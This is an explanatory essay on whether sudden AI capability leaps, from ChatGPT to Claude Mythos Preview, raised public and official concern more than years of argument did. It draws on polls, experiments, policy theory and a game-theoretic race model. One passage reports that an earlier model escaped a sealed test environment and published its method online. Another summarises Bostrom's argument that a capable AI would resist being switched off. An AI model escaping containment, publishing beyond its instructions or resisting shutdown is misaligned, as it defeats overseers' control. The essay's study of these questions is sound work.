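# Capability shocks and concern about AI: whether sudden leaps moved the public and those in power

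## What is a capability shock, and what could it move?

A capability shock is a sudden, widely noticed leap in what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The best-known case is the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By then researchers had argued for years, mostly to small audiences, that advanced AI could be dangerous. Polls and government records can help show whether a handful of releases did more than those years of argument to worry the public, change experts' minds and move governments to act, but some terms need to be defined first.

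Arguments, incidents and warnings from insiders can affect the public in the same ways as a capability shock. An argument is a book, paper or open letter that gives reasons to expect trouble. The reader has to follow a chain of inference, often about systems that nobody has built yet. An incident is an event in which a deployed or tested system does harm or escapes its limits. A warning from an insider depends on the speaker's credibility. When the head of an AI company admits to being worried, listeners can judge the source even if they can't judge the reasoning. In a capability shock, people watch the system do something, or use it themselves, and draw their own conclusions. They may decide that AI is frightening, or that it is very useful for something like homework.

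A release rarely involves a capability shock alone. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The shock was what Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document for the model, calls a "striking leap" in its test scores. The announcement published the same day, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also warned that the fallout if such skills spread "could be severe", and argued that defenders had to act before attackers caught up. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed that day that an earlier version of the model had escaped a sealed test environment, as testers had told it to, and had then posted details of its method on public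 websites. Anyone who grew worried on 8 April could have been reacting to the leap, the flaws, the warning or the incident, and a poll taken before and after could not show which.

This bundling began before Mythos. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), an overview of OpenAI's models, the launch of GPT-4 set the precedent of publishing test results, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together.

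### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Both come from OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, and both rest on language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to answer questions usefully. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it in the launch post as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model that took an instruction and returned a response. ChatGPT could hold a conversation, handle follow-up questions, correct itself and challenge a false premise. As an example, OpenAI asked both models to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote a few cheerful sentences about how excited he was, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then imagined the visit anyway. OpenAI also admitted in the post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense.

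Much of the leap that the public saw in ChatGPT was in access, because it offered on a free web page abilities that developers could already pay to use in a clumsier form. OpenAI had built it on a model from its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. People inside the company saw it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology, according to Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," Liam Fedus of OpenAI told him. VentureBeat covered the launch as one more part of the GPT-3.5 series, in an article that also described an upgraded model for developers. OpenAI had shelved the project in autumn 2022 and revived it only when the alternatives failed to catch on internally, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who collected the makers' recollections for the chatbot's third birthday. Even so, a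 million people signed up in five days.

With GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, the gain was in the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) sets its scores beside those of GPT-3.5:

- On a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, it scored 298 out of 400, against 213.
- On an advanced school calculus exam it got 4 out of 5, against 1.
- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it answered 86.4% correctly, against 70.0%.
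- On short programming tasks it solved 67.0%, against 48.1%.

GPT-4 could also take images as input, though the public had to wait for that feature. It scored 2 out of 5 on each of two school English exams, no better than its predecessor. Not everyone would have noticed the change. OpenAI acknowledged on its launch page that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-4's answer on about 70% of prompts.

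Press coverage emphasized the exams. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, put the bar exam near the top of her report, next to a caution that the old limitations remained. OpenAI had placed GPT-4's score around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, showed that this figure holds only against people who sit the exam in February, most of whom have already failed it in July. Against first-time takers, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile and GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd. The jump was real, but the top-10% figure overstated GPT-4's rank. That figure is still arguably the one that matters for explaining public reactions in March 2023, because it is the one people heard.

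How sudden a capability shock is depends on who experiences it. GPT-4 surprised its makers much less than it surprised outsiders. OpenAI's engineers had forecast its final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

### The releases, and who could use them

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind), a program that plays the board game Go | Nobody outside the company; the public could watch it beat the champion Lee Sedol |
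| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Developers whom OpenAI admitted from a waiting list |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Anyone who signed up, free of charge |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Paying ChatGPT subscribers, up to a cap; developers from a waiting list |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Anyone, through a website or by downloading the model |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | All ChatGPT users, with a cap for those who did not pay |
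| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations; no general release |

DeepSeek R1 does not fit the definition neatly. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) advertised performance on a par with o1, a model OpenAI already had. The news was that a Chinese company had built R1, that it cost so little to use, and that anyone could download it.

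GPT-5 was far more widely available than Mythos Preview, which almost everybody could only read about. OpenAI's *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at nearly 700 million people a week when GPT-5 came out. Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) reported that free users would also get the new model, until they hit a limit and were moved to a smaller one.

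Defining a capability shock as something widely noticed would also guarantee that attention rises after one. A fair test needs releases chosen for the size of the technical step, including those that few people outside the field noticed at the time. GPT-3 is probably the best candidate. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), a HISTORY.com page, describes it as the model of "an astonishing 175 billion parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on which the later chatbot built, but only developers could try it.

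### Attention, concern, salience and policy

To say that a release "woke people up" can mean that it changed attention, concern, salience or policy. Attention is how much people search for, read about or talk about AI, whatever they think of it. Researchers track it with search data, counts of news articles and numbers of users. Concern is how worried people say they are in surveys. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Salience is how high people rank AI among the issues that matter to them. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem or to rank a list of issues. Policy is what governments do, and it can be tracked through dated records such as bills, executive orders, budgets and the creation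 of new agencies. Mentions in parliamentary debates fall between attention and policy, since they show legislators' attention more than any decision.

A rise in one of these need not raise the next. Someone who looks up ChatGPT may be afraid of it, or may want help with an essay. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them a great deal may rarely think about it otherwise, and may vote on rents and hospitals. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. They add that the vast majority of survey questions about AI ask what people think, so the polls are better evidence of judgement than of fear or willingness to act.

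The link between salience and policy is even weaker. A few alarmed officials can act on an issue that voters rank near the bottom, while legislation on an issue voters consider important can be stuck in committee for years. Government action can also draw public attention, as when news of an AI summit leads people to search for the topic. The attention and concern of elites (leading researchers, company heads, senior officials and legislators) can change even when the public's do not.

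### Reading polls and search data

For any claim about a release's effect on opinion, the most useful fact about a poll is its fieldwork dates, the days when the pollster collected the answers. Publication dates mislead because they can fall months later. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the fieldwork dates of five American surveys. Pew published one of them on 16 September 2026 but collected the answers on 22–28 June, so the survey can't show anything about opinion in July or August. Quinnipiac University polled on 19–23 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its figures can serve only as a baseline for that release. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey ran from 16 June to 19 July, so it would mix answers from before and after an event in early July.

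Polls also differ in how they find respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. An opt-in panel takes whoever signs up. Roser left out opt-in polls and, to show why, cites one in which a fifth of under-30s in the United States endorsed the claim that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its probability panel and got 3%. Excluding opt-in polls may be a little too strict for studying change, because shifts in their results deserve some trust even though the percentages themselves deserve little. If a panel is biased in the same way every month, the bias largely cancels when one month is compared with the next. Some opt-in polls also run far more often than Pew's.

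A three-point rise in concern between polls taken before and after a launch could easily be sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is about 0.98/√n, or roughly 2.6 percentage points for Quinnipiac's 1,397 respondents. The margin on the difference between two such polls is √2 times as large, about 3.7 points, and weighting the sample to match the population widens it further.

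Pollsters can also change a question's wording partway through a trend. Roser notes that in November 2021 Pew opened its question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs"; the later version uses just "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew kept the answer options and reports the results as one trend, which is defensible. But the 2021 survey is the baseline for measuring ChatGPT's effect, so the new wording may account for some of any difference in later surveys.

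Google Trends, the usual measure of attention, shows how often people search for a term on a scale from 0 to 100. Google takes a sample of searches and divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period, which gives a share. The Google News Initiative, the company's training programme for journalists, explains the second step: each point on the graph is divided by the highest one. In symbols:

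index = 100 × (share in this period ÷ highest share on the graph)

The scale therefore doesn't show absolute search numbers. If a term rises from 1 search in a million to 50 in a million, the graph shows a rise from 2 to 100. If the graph is then extended to a later year in which the term reached 500 in a million, the old peak falls to 10 and the old baseline to almost zero, though searches in the earlier year haven't changed. The Google News Initiative has trainees try this with searches for veganism, where a longer time range moves the 100 to a different date. Similarly, AlphaGo's 2016 spike can look large or negligible depending on whether the graph extends past the release of ChatGPT.

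Google adds random noise to protect privacy, shows rarely searched terms as zero and warns that Trends is "not a scientific poll". A spike means many people searched "for some unspecified reason". Trends presumably no longer counts people who ask a chatbot their questions about AI instead of searching Google.

### What should happen if leaps matter more than argument

If leaps move people more than argument does, search interest should jump within days of a release, and by more than it does after a prominent book or open letter. Concern should be fairly steady in surveys before the release, when the arguments were already in print, and higher in the first survey whose fieldwork begins after it. It should also stay higher once the novelty has worn off. Any change in salience should appear in polls over the following months. Officials should act after the weeks or months that drafting takes,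 and their documents should mention the release or the abilities it displayed. Little should change during periods with plenty of argument but no big release.

If arguments raised concern, it should already be climbing well before November 2022, or should step up when letters and books appear. A mixed account is also possible. Theories of focusing events (sudden events that draw the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time) tend to support one, in which a leap moves officials only where somebody has a worked-out proposal ready. If concern rises at the same pace through launches and lulls, that would be strong evidence against the leaps as the cause.

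Comparing GPT-5 with Mythos Preview helps to split the hypothesis further. If people are persuaded by using a system, GPT-5 should have moved far more of them. If they are persuaded by a display of dangerous ability, Mythos Preview should have had the larger effect, even though hardly anyone could use it. Timing alone cannot separate either effect from everything else that happened in the same weeks.

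The dates are also less certain than the table suggests, because elites often see a model before its public launch. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which opened in February 2023, already ran on a version of GPT-4. Representatives Don Beyer and Ted Lieu say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had demonstrated GPT-4 in Congress that January, and OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test the model for dangers before launch. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, and the company was already discussing it with American officials. An official who changed course in February 2023 may therefore have already been reacting to GPT-4. This leeway calls for some suspicion, because with enough private previews, anyone who believes in capability shocks can make almost any date fit.

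## Why might a sudden leap persuade people whom argument had not?

Legislators and voters can attend to only a few problems at a time. An event gives them a reason to act on one this week, unlike an argument that has been in print for ten years. Political scientists and psychologists worked out how this happens long before ChatGPT, mostly by studying oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents, which a new chatbot only partly resembles.

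### Events, windows and fading attention

John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American federal government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and concluded that policy comes from three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to believe that some condition needs action, often after a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists spend years refining proposals. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the national mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change lets advocates join all three streams. It soon closes, so advocates need to have their proposal ready.

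An AI release can present governments with a problem but not with a proposal for solving it. If Kingdon is right, we should expect the measures that follow a release to closely resemble ones specialists had already drafted, and governments without a draft to give speeches instead. We should also expect advocates, including companies, to promote the solutions they already favoured as answers to the new problem. This makes it harder to compare the influence of leaps and arguments, because years of argument may be what fills the policy stream with proposals.

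In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". Such an event is fairly rare, becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time, and causes harm, or suggests greater harm to come, mainly to one place or group. ChatGPT's launch meets some of these conditions, and researchers who studied tweets have treated it as a focusing event. But it caused no physical destruction, and the closest equivalent was probably teachers receiving essays they suspected a chatbot had written. GPT-4 doesn't fit the timing condition well either, because some members of Congress saw it before the public did. Birkland found that events had more effect where an organised community was ready to use them, as engineers and seismologists were for earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby. On that view, the response to an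 AI release should depend heavily on who had organised beforehand.

Something that hurts nobody can still frighten people. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the public judges a hazard largely by how much dread it inspires and how poorly anyone seems to understand it. A train crash can kill many people without much wider effect, because trains are familiar and well understood. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody outright but transformed the nuclear industry, because people took it as a sign of what else might go wrong. By this reasoning, public alarm at an AI release depends less on the harm done in the first week than on what the release suggests about the next system. Familiarity should also reduce alarm, so GPT-5, which reached an audience that had used chatbots for years, should have alarmed people less than Claude Mythos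 Preview.

How long any of this lasts is the subject of Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs, an economist, described a cycle with five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed while the public takes little notice.
2. The public discovers the problem, with alarm and a good deal of confidence that society can fix it.
3. People realise what a fix would cost.
4. Interest declines.
5. The problem gets less attention than at its peak but more than before, and the agencies set up during the excitement carry on working.

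Searches and headlines should therefore peak soon after a release and then fall, while new institutions should survive. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that don't hurt most people day to day and that stop being exciting. AI may not meet that last condition, because a new model renews the excitement every few months.

### The fire alarm

Alarm spreads more easily when people who notice a danger say so, but they often keep quiet. Yudkowsky based a theory of complacency about AI on this silence in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian research group where Yudkowsky works, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

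Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference only 10%. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so people can leave without looking foolish.

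Yudkowsky argues that AGI will never have a clear alarm, because any sign short of AGI itself will be arguable. When a machine does something that people thought would take real intelligence, they learn partly that machines have improved and partly that the task was easier than it looked, and anyone who prefers the second explanation can choose it. Even insiders misjudge how far off an advance is. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also recalls asking a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was remote, to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence came from what was respectable to say and had little to do with any forecast.

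Grace (2021), who agrees with about half of the essay, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stay put even though an alarm is ringing. She thinks embarrassment slows the response to a risk but doesn't stop it, because evidence accumulates and a few people speak up early, which makes it less awkward for the rest. She allows that an alarm may still help by giving cautious people something objective to point to. ChatGPT seems to have done something similar for people already worried about AI, who could now show a sceptical relative a working system instead of explaining an argument.

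Yudkowsky claimed that no event would make it common knowledge that AGI was near and that action was due. He never said that worry would stay flat, so a rise in worry after ChatGPT or GPT-4 does not alone count against him. One of the signs he attributed to sceptical researchers was AI "seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation". ChatGPT arguably passed that test within days, and researchers went on disagreeing about how far off AGI was. The same has happened with other candidates. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical example, provided that people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that AI systems have since reached that standard, more than a decade ahead of forecasters' predictions, but no general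 agreement followed.

Yudkowsky's argument about embarrassment looks weaker. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. Whatever the cause, saying this in public had become far less embarrassing, and nobody had first proved that AGI was close. Yudkowsky did allow that blatant signs might make people more willing to speak shortly before the end. Grace's ratchet fits the episode better, though it would fit almost any history in which concern rises. It would fit less well if concern had jumped in a single step and then stopped.

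### What using the system does to a person

A simpler mechanism is that someone tries the system, sees what it can do and becomes worried, regardless of how other people react. Researchers can test this by comparing people who are given the system to try with people who are not.

In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran the most direct test, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). They had 1,041 working-age adults in the UK improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing texts and answer questions on a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards the two groups were about equally likely, on average, to expect to lose their jobs to a machine or to somebody better with technology. The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points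 less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it.

That is close to the opposite of what should happen if using AI persuades people. The average does hide some movement. Among people without a degree, 6% of the control group feared losing their job to someone more skilled with technology, compared with 14% of those who had used ChatGPT. The experiment also has a serious weakness as a guide to the shock of November 2022, because everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account. Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge that this would mute any "wow" effect. But 23% of the sample said they never used their account, and the results looked much the same without the frequent users.

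In a master's thesis, *AI and the Future of Politics*, Manschein (2023) compared the effects of using a chatbot with those of watching a video about the technology. His final sample was 752 working-age Germans, surveyed in May and June 2023. In one group, 199 people chatted freely for three minutes with a bot built on GPT-3.5. Another 226 watched a two-minute video about how such systems could change jobs like teaching and law, and a control group of 327 did neither. In the control group, 52% agreed that the will of the people should be the most important principle in politics, compared with 62% to 64% in the other two groups. There was no clear effect on answers to two other questions about populism or on views about redistribution.

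The video worked about as well as the chat, which gives no support to the idea that first-hand use is especially persuasive. The thesis provides little evidence about worry itself, because Manschein asked only the treated groups how they felt about AI. Among them, 25% were negative, 29% sceptical and 36% positive, but there are no answers from the control group to compare these with.

Information without a demonstration tends to change what people believe more than what they do. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to take a survey between November 2023 and January 2024, and about 29% responded. They showed a random group experts' judgements of whether ChatGPT could halve the time needed for particular tasks in their own jobs. This closed about 15% of the gap between the workers' beliefs and the experts', and much of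 the shift remained two weeks later. But these workers were no more likely than the others to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks. The experiment did not measure worry, but among workers who saw a benefit and still didn't plan to use ChatGPT, fewer than 10% cited a fear of being replaced or becoming dependent. Far more said they needed training or that their employer restricted its use.

Forecasts also seem to have little effect. When Menon and Zhang gave people forecasts that automation would come sooner, their worry about jobs barely changed. Haslberger and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhang in which information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences.

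None of these studies can test the fire alarm or focusing event explanations, because an experiment changes what one person sees without changing how colleagues, newspapers and ministers respond. The control groups had also lived through ChatGPT's launch. A release might slightly reassure each user and still force ministers to talk about AI.

### What an hour of argument does

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of argument at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Attendees anonymously answered the same questions before and after the event. In one answer, they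 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look more like 20 points. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

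| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing before. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it means very little. The pattern among the rest suggests that the argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it properly.

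The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, their median answer was about 50%, against 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. These levels are useless as a guide to public opinion. Self-selection distorts the change less, because the survey compares each person's answer with their own an hour earlier, but people who attend may be unusually open to persuasion. The study had no comparison group and no later follow-up. Some of the rise could be politeness towards the speaker, who is also a co-author of the study, and it may have faded within days.

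Even so, the contrast with the British experiment counts against the view that leaps persuade people and arguments don't. An hour of argument raised listeners' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, while a half-hour session built around using ChatGPT made people less inclined to see a threat. The questions and audiences differed too much to compare the sizes of the effects, but their directions suggest that arguments may have had little influence before 2022 more because few people heard them than because they were unpersuasive. Soares had 180 listeners, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience in its first week. A leap could therefore work indirectly, by getting a large audience to listen to an argument it had previously ignored.

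### Why worried leaders might race anyway

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that an event may change nothing even if it alarms the people in charge. He models two rivals racing to deploy AGI and considers the effect of a warning shot, a limited disaster that people expect to make governments and companies more cautious.

In the model V is the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the cost of a catastrophe to each side. The side that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The two payoffs are:

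leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both, because a disaster hits the follower just as hard. A side prefers to go first once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's, and when Tan sets the two equal, D drops out:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

To break even on deployment, counting its own expected losses from a catastrophe, the leader would need a much larger prize:

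V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each side deploys at an expected loss because it expects to do even worse by letting the other go first. In a made-up example with I = 10, D = 100, π = 0.5 and nothing for the loser, the race triggers at V = 20, but deployment breaks even only at V = 120. If a warning shot persuades everybody that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the break-even value rises to 220 and the trigger stays at 20.

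The problem gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a company puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45. The trigger falls to 10, and then to zero after the warning shot, because keeping the rival from going first now seems even more urgent.

Tan allows that a warning shot can matter if it leads regulators to change the payoffs. They could make a developer put up a deposit that it loses if it deploys without a safety certificate, or make the winner share the prize. In the model, an equal split removes the incentive to go first. Kingdon's argument applies here too, since someone must already have drafted such a scheme when the disaster happens.

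The result depends on some strong assumptions. Tan treats a disaster as news about D, but people would probably also learn from a real accident that their systems are less safe than they thought, which lowers π. That raises the trigger in his formula. Halving π to 0.25 moves it from 20 to 40, so it would be reached later, though still far below break-even. The follower's payoff also assumes that the rival deploys as soon as one side holds back, so restraint by both is never an option. Abraham, Kavner and Moon include that option in a 2025 model for the RAND Corporation, which Tan discusses, and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan answers that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that this race is already under way.

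Tan's conclusion is bleaker for a capability shock than for a warning shot. A disaster shows the racers how bad failure would be, but a leap in ability also shows them that the prize is larger or closer than they had thought. In the example, a government that put V at 15 would have waited. If an impressive release persuades it that V is actually 30, it deploys, however much the same release has frightened it.

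## What had argument achieved before ChatGPT?

When ChatGPT appeared, people worried about advanced AI had been making their case to a wide audience for about eight years. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an extremely capable machine could pursue any goal, good or bad, and that nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. If its abilities grew quickly, its makers might be unable to correct a badly chosen goal.

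Famous people spread a shorter version of the argument. In October 2014 Elon Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. The following month both signed a much milder open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit they advised. The four-paragraph letter praised AI's potential to end disease and poverty, and called for research on keeping systems safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who circulated it, wanted a text that people who feared superintelligence could sign alongside colleagues who thought the press was maligning their field. More than 150 people signed at first. Because the letter didn't call for legislation, the lack of new laws in 2015 doesn't show that it failed.

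Its effect on research is easier to see. Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants that same month. In 2017 the institute brought researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI, some of them about superintelligence. California's legislature endorsed the principles the next year in a non-binding resolution. Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The field was still tiny in 2022, when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe.

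The argument also helped to create the companies behind the later leaps. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In December of that year he, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Without the argument, something like ChatGPT might have come later or from somebody else, so leaps and arguments are not fully separate causes.

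### What the public and researchers thought

Pollsters seldom asked Americans about AI before 2017, though Monmouth University did in 2015. In a 2017 Morning Consult online poll of 2,200 people, half agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). The share who agreed is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them. When the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, polled 1,535 internet users on 9–11 May 2018, 32% called AI a threat to humans and 24% said it was no threat. Only 12% were very worried.

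Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports the most detailed early survey. Baobao Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that they had surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. GovAI, the Oxford centre behind the survey, reports in *High-level machine intelligence* that 34% of respondents expected such machines to be harmful for humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. About 26% expected them to do good. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, while AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect the chance to reach 50% until 2061.

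So more than four years before ChatGPT, many Americans already expected very powerful AI soon, and a third expected it to turn out badly. But they didn't treat it as urgent. In GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 82% of respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management, yet respondents rated AI among the least likely and least damaging of 15 global risks for the next ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans may not have seen AI as a serious danger, or may have thought the danger lay more than ten years off. The second explanation fits the answers about extinction better.

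None of these polls shows that Bostrom or Musk changed anyone's mind. They all came after the warnings, there are no earlier results to compare them with, and decades of films about hostile robots could have produced the same answers.

The evidence of change is better among researchers. In 2016 and again in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish in machine learning. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%. The rise can't all be credited to argument, because GPT-3 and several other advances came between the two surveys.

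### What legislators and officials said

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 left almost no trace in parliamentary records. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, from an annual project at Stanford University, found few mentions of AI or machine learning before 2016 in the proceedings of the US Congress or the British and Canadian parliaments. By 2020, the yearly total had reached 129 mentions in Congress and 283 in the UK Parliament (AI Index, 2021).

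Those two figures are not comparable. The McKinsey Global Institute counted each event in Congress once, however many members mentioned AI, but counted every separate remark in the UK. It also searched only for the full phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so it missed members who just said "AI". The trend within each country is more reliable.

The number of American bills, committee reports and research briefings for Congress that referred to AI also rose, from 149 in 2017–18 to 486 in 2019–20, according to a separate count by Bloomberg Government. Half of the 486 were briefings from the Congressional Research Service, and 173 were pieces of legislation. Few such bills became law. Morgan Lewis' *Increases in Global Artificial Intelligence Legislation Noted in AI Report* (2022) puts the federal pass rate at 2%, while states enacted 20% of the 131 AI bills proposed in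 2021.

Legislators' attention to AI was therefore growing quickly well before ChatGPT, which makes it hard to credit the chatbot with starting that growth. But argument didn't necessarily start it either. The growth began in 2016, the year of AlphaGo and more than a year after the best-known warnings.

A count of mentions also doesn't show what the speakers were worried about, if anything. The press connected AI with work more often than with bias or weapons. In the AI news coverage from January 2017 onward that the 2019 AI Index analysed, 17.7% of articles also mentioned jobs or employment, 2.4% bias, and 0.99% killer robots or autonomous weapons.

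Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied the American government much more closely, analysing 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in all. He used Kingdon's theory of policy streams and tagged paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. He sorted the events into "traditional" ones, which concern the economy, military rivalry and technical progress, and "transformative" ones, which are protests, scandals and disasters.

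Nearly 96% of the events that officials cited were what Schiff counted as traditional, a category that includes wins at games, technical advances and expert warnings. Forty documents mentioned at least one of these events. Only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, even though wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and crashes of self-driving cars had made headlines. Among the expert warnings, Schiff found that those of Hawking and Musk were "hardly present". Officials noticed leaps in ability, but they seem to have taken them mainly as signs of an economic and military race.

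Of the 63 documents, 57 raised ethics somewhere and 41 discussed fairness or bias. But innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents, and ethics in only 12. The problem officials raised most often was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment together made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned. Value alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people actually want, is the closest of these to Bostrom's concern. Only 13 documents treated public opinion as a factor.

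Schiff did all the coding himself, and his sample consists mostly of papers from executive agencies, which leaves out hearings, lobbying and private meetings. An official could also have read Bostrom without citing him in a budget document. Still, the extinction argument is hard to find in the documents the government itself listed as key, which is evidence that it had not won over Washington by 2020.

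The British government had gone a little further, at least in its stated policy. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, it promised to take seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that doesn't share human aims, though the strategy was mostly about growth, skills and investment.

### People and proposals in waiting

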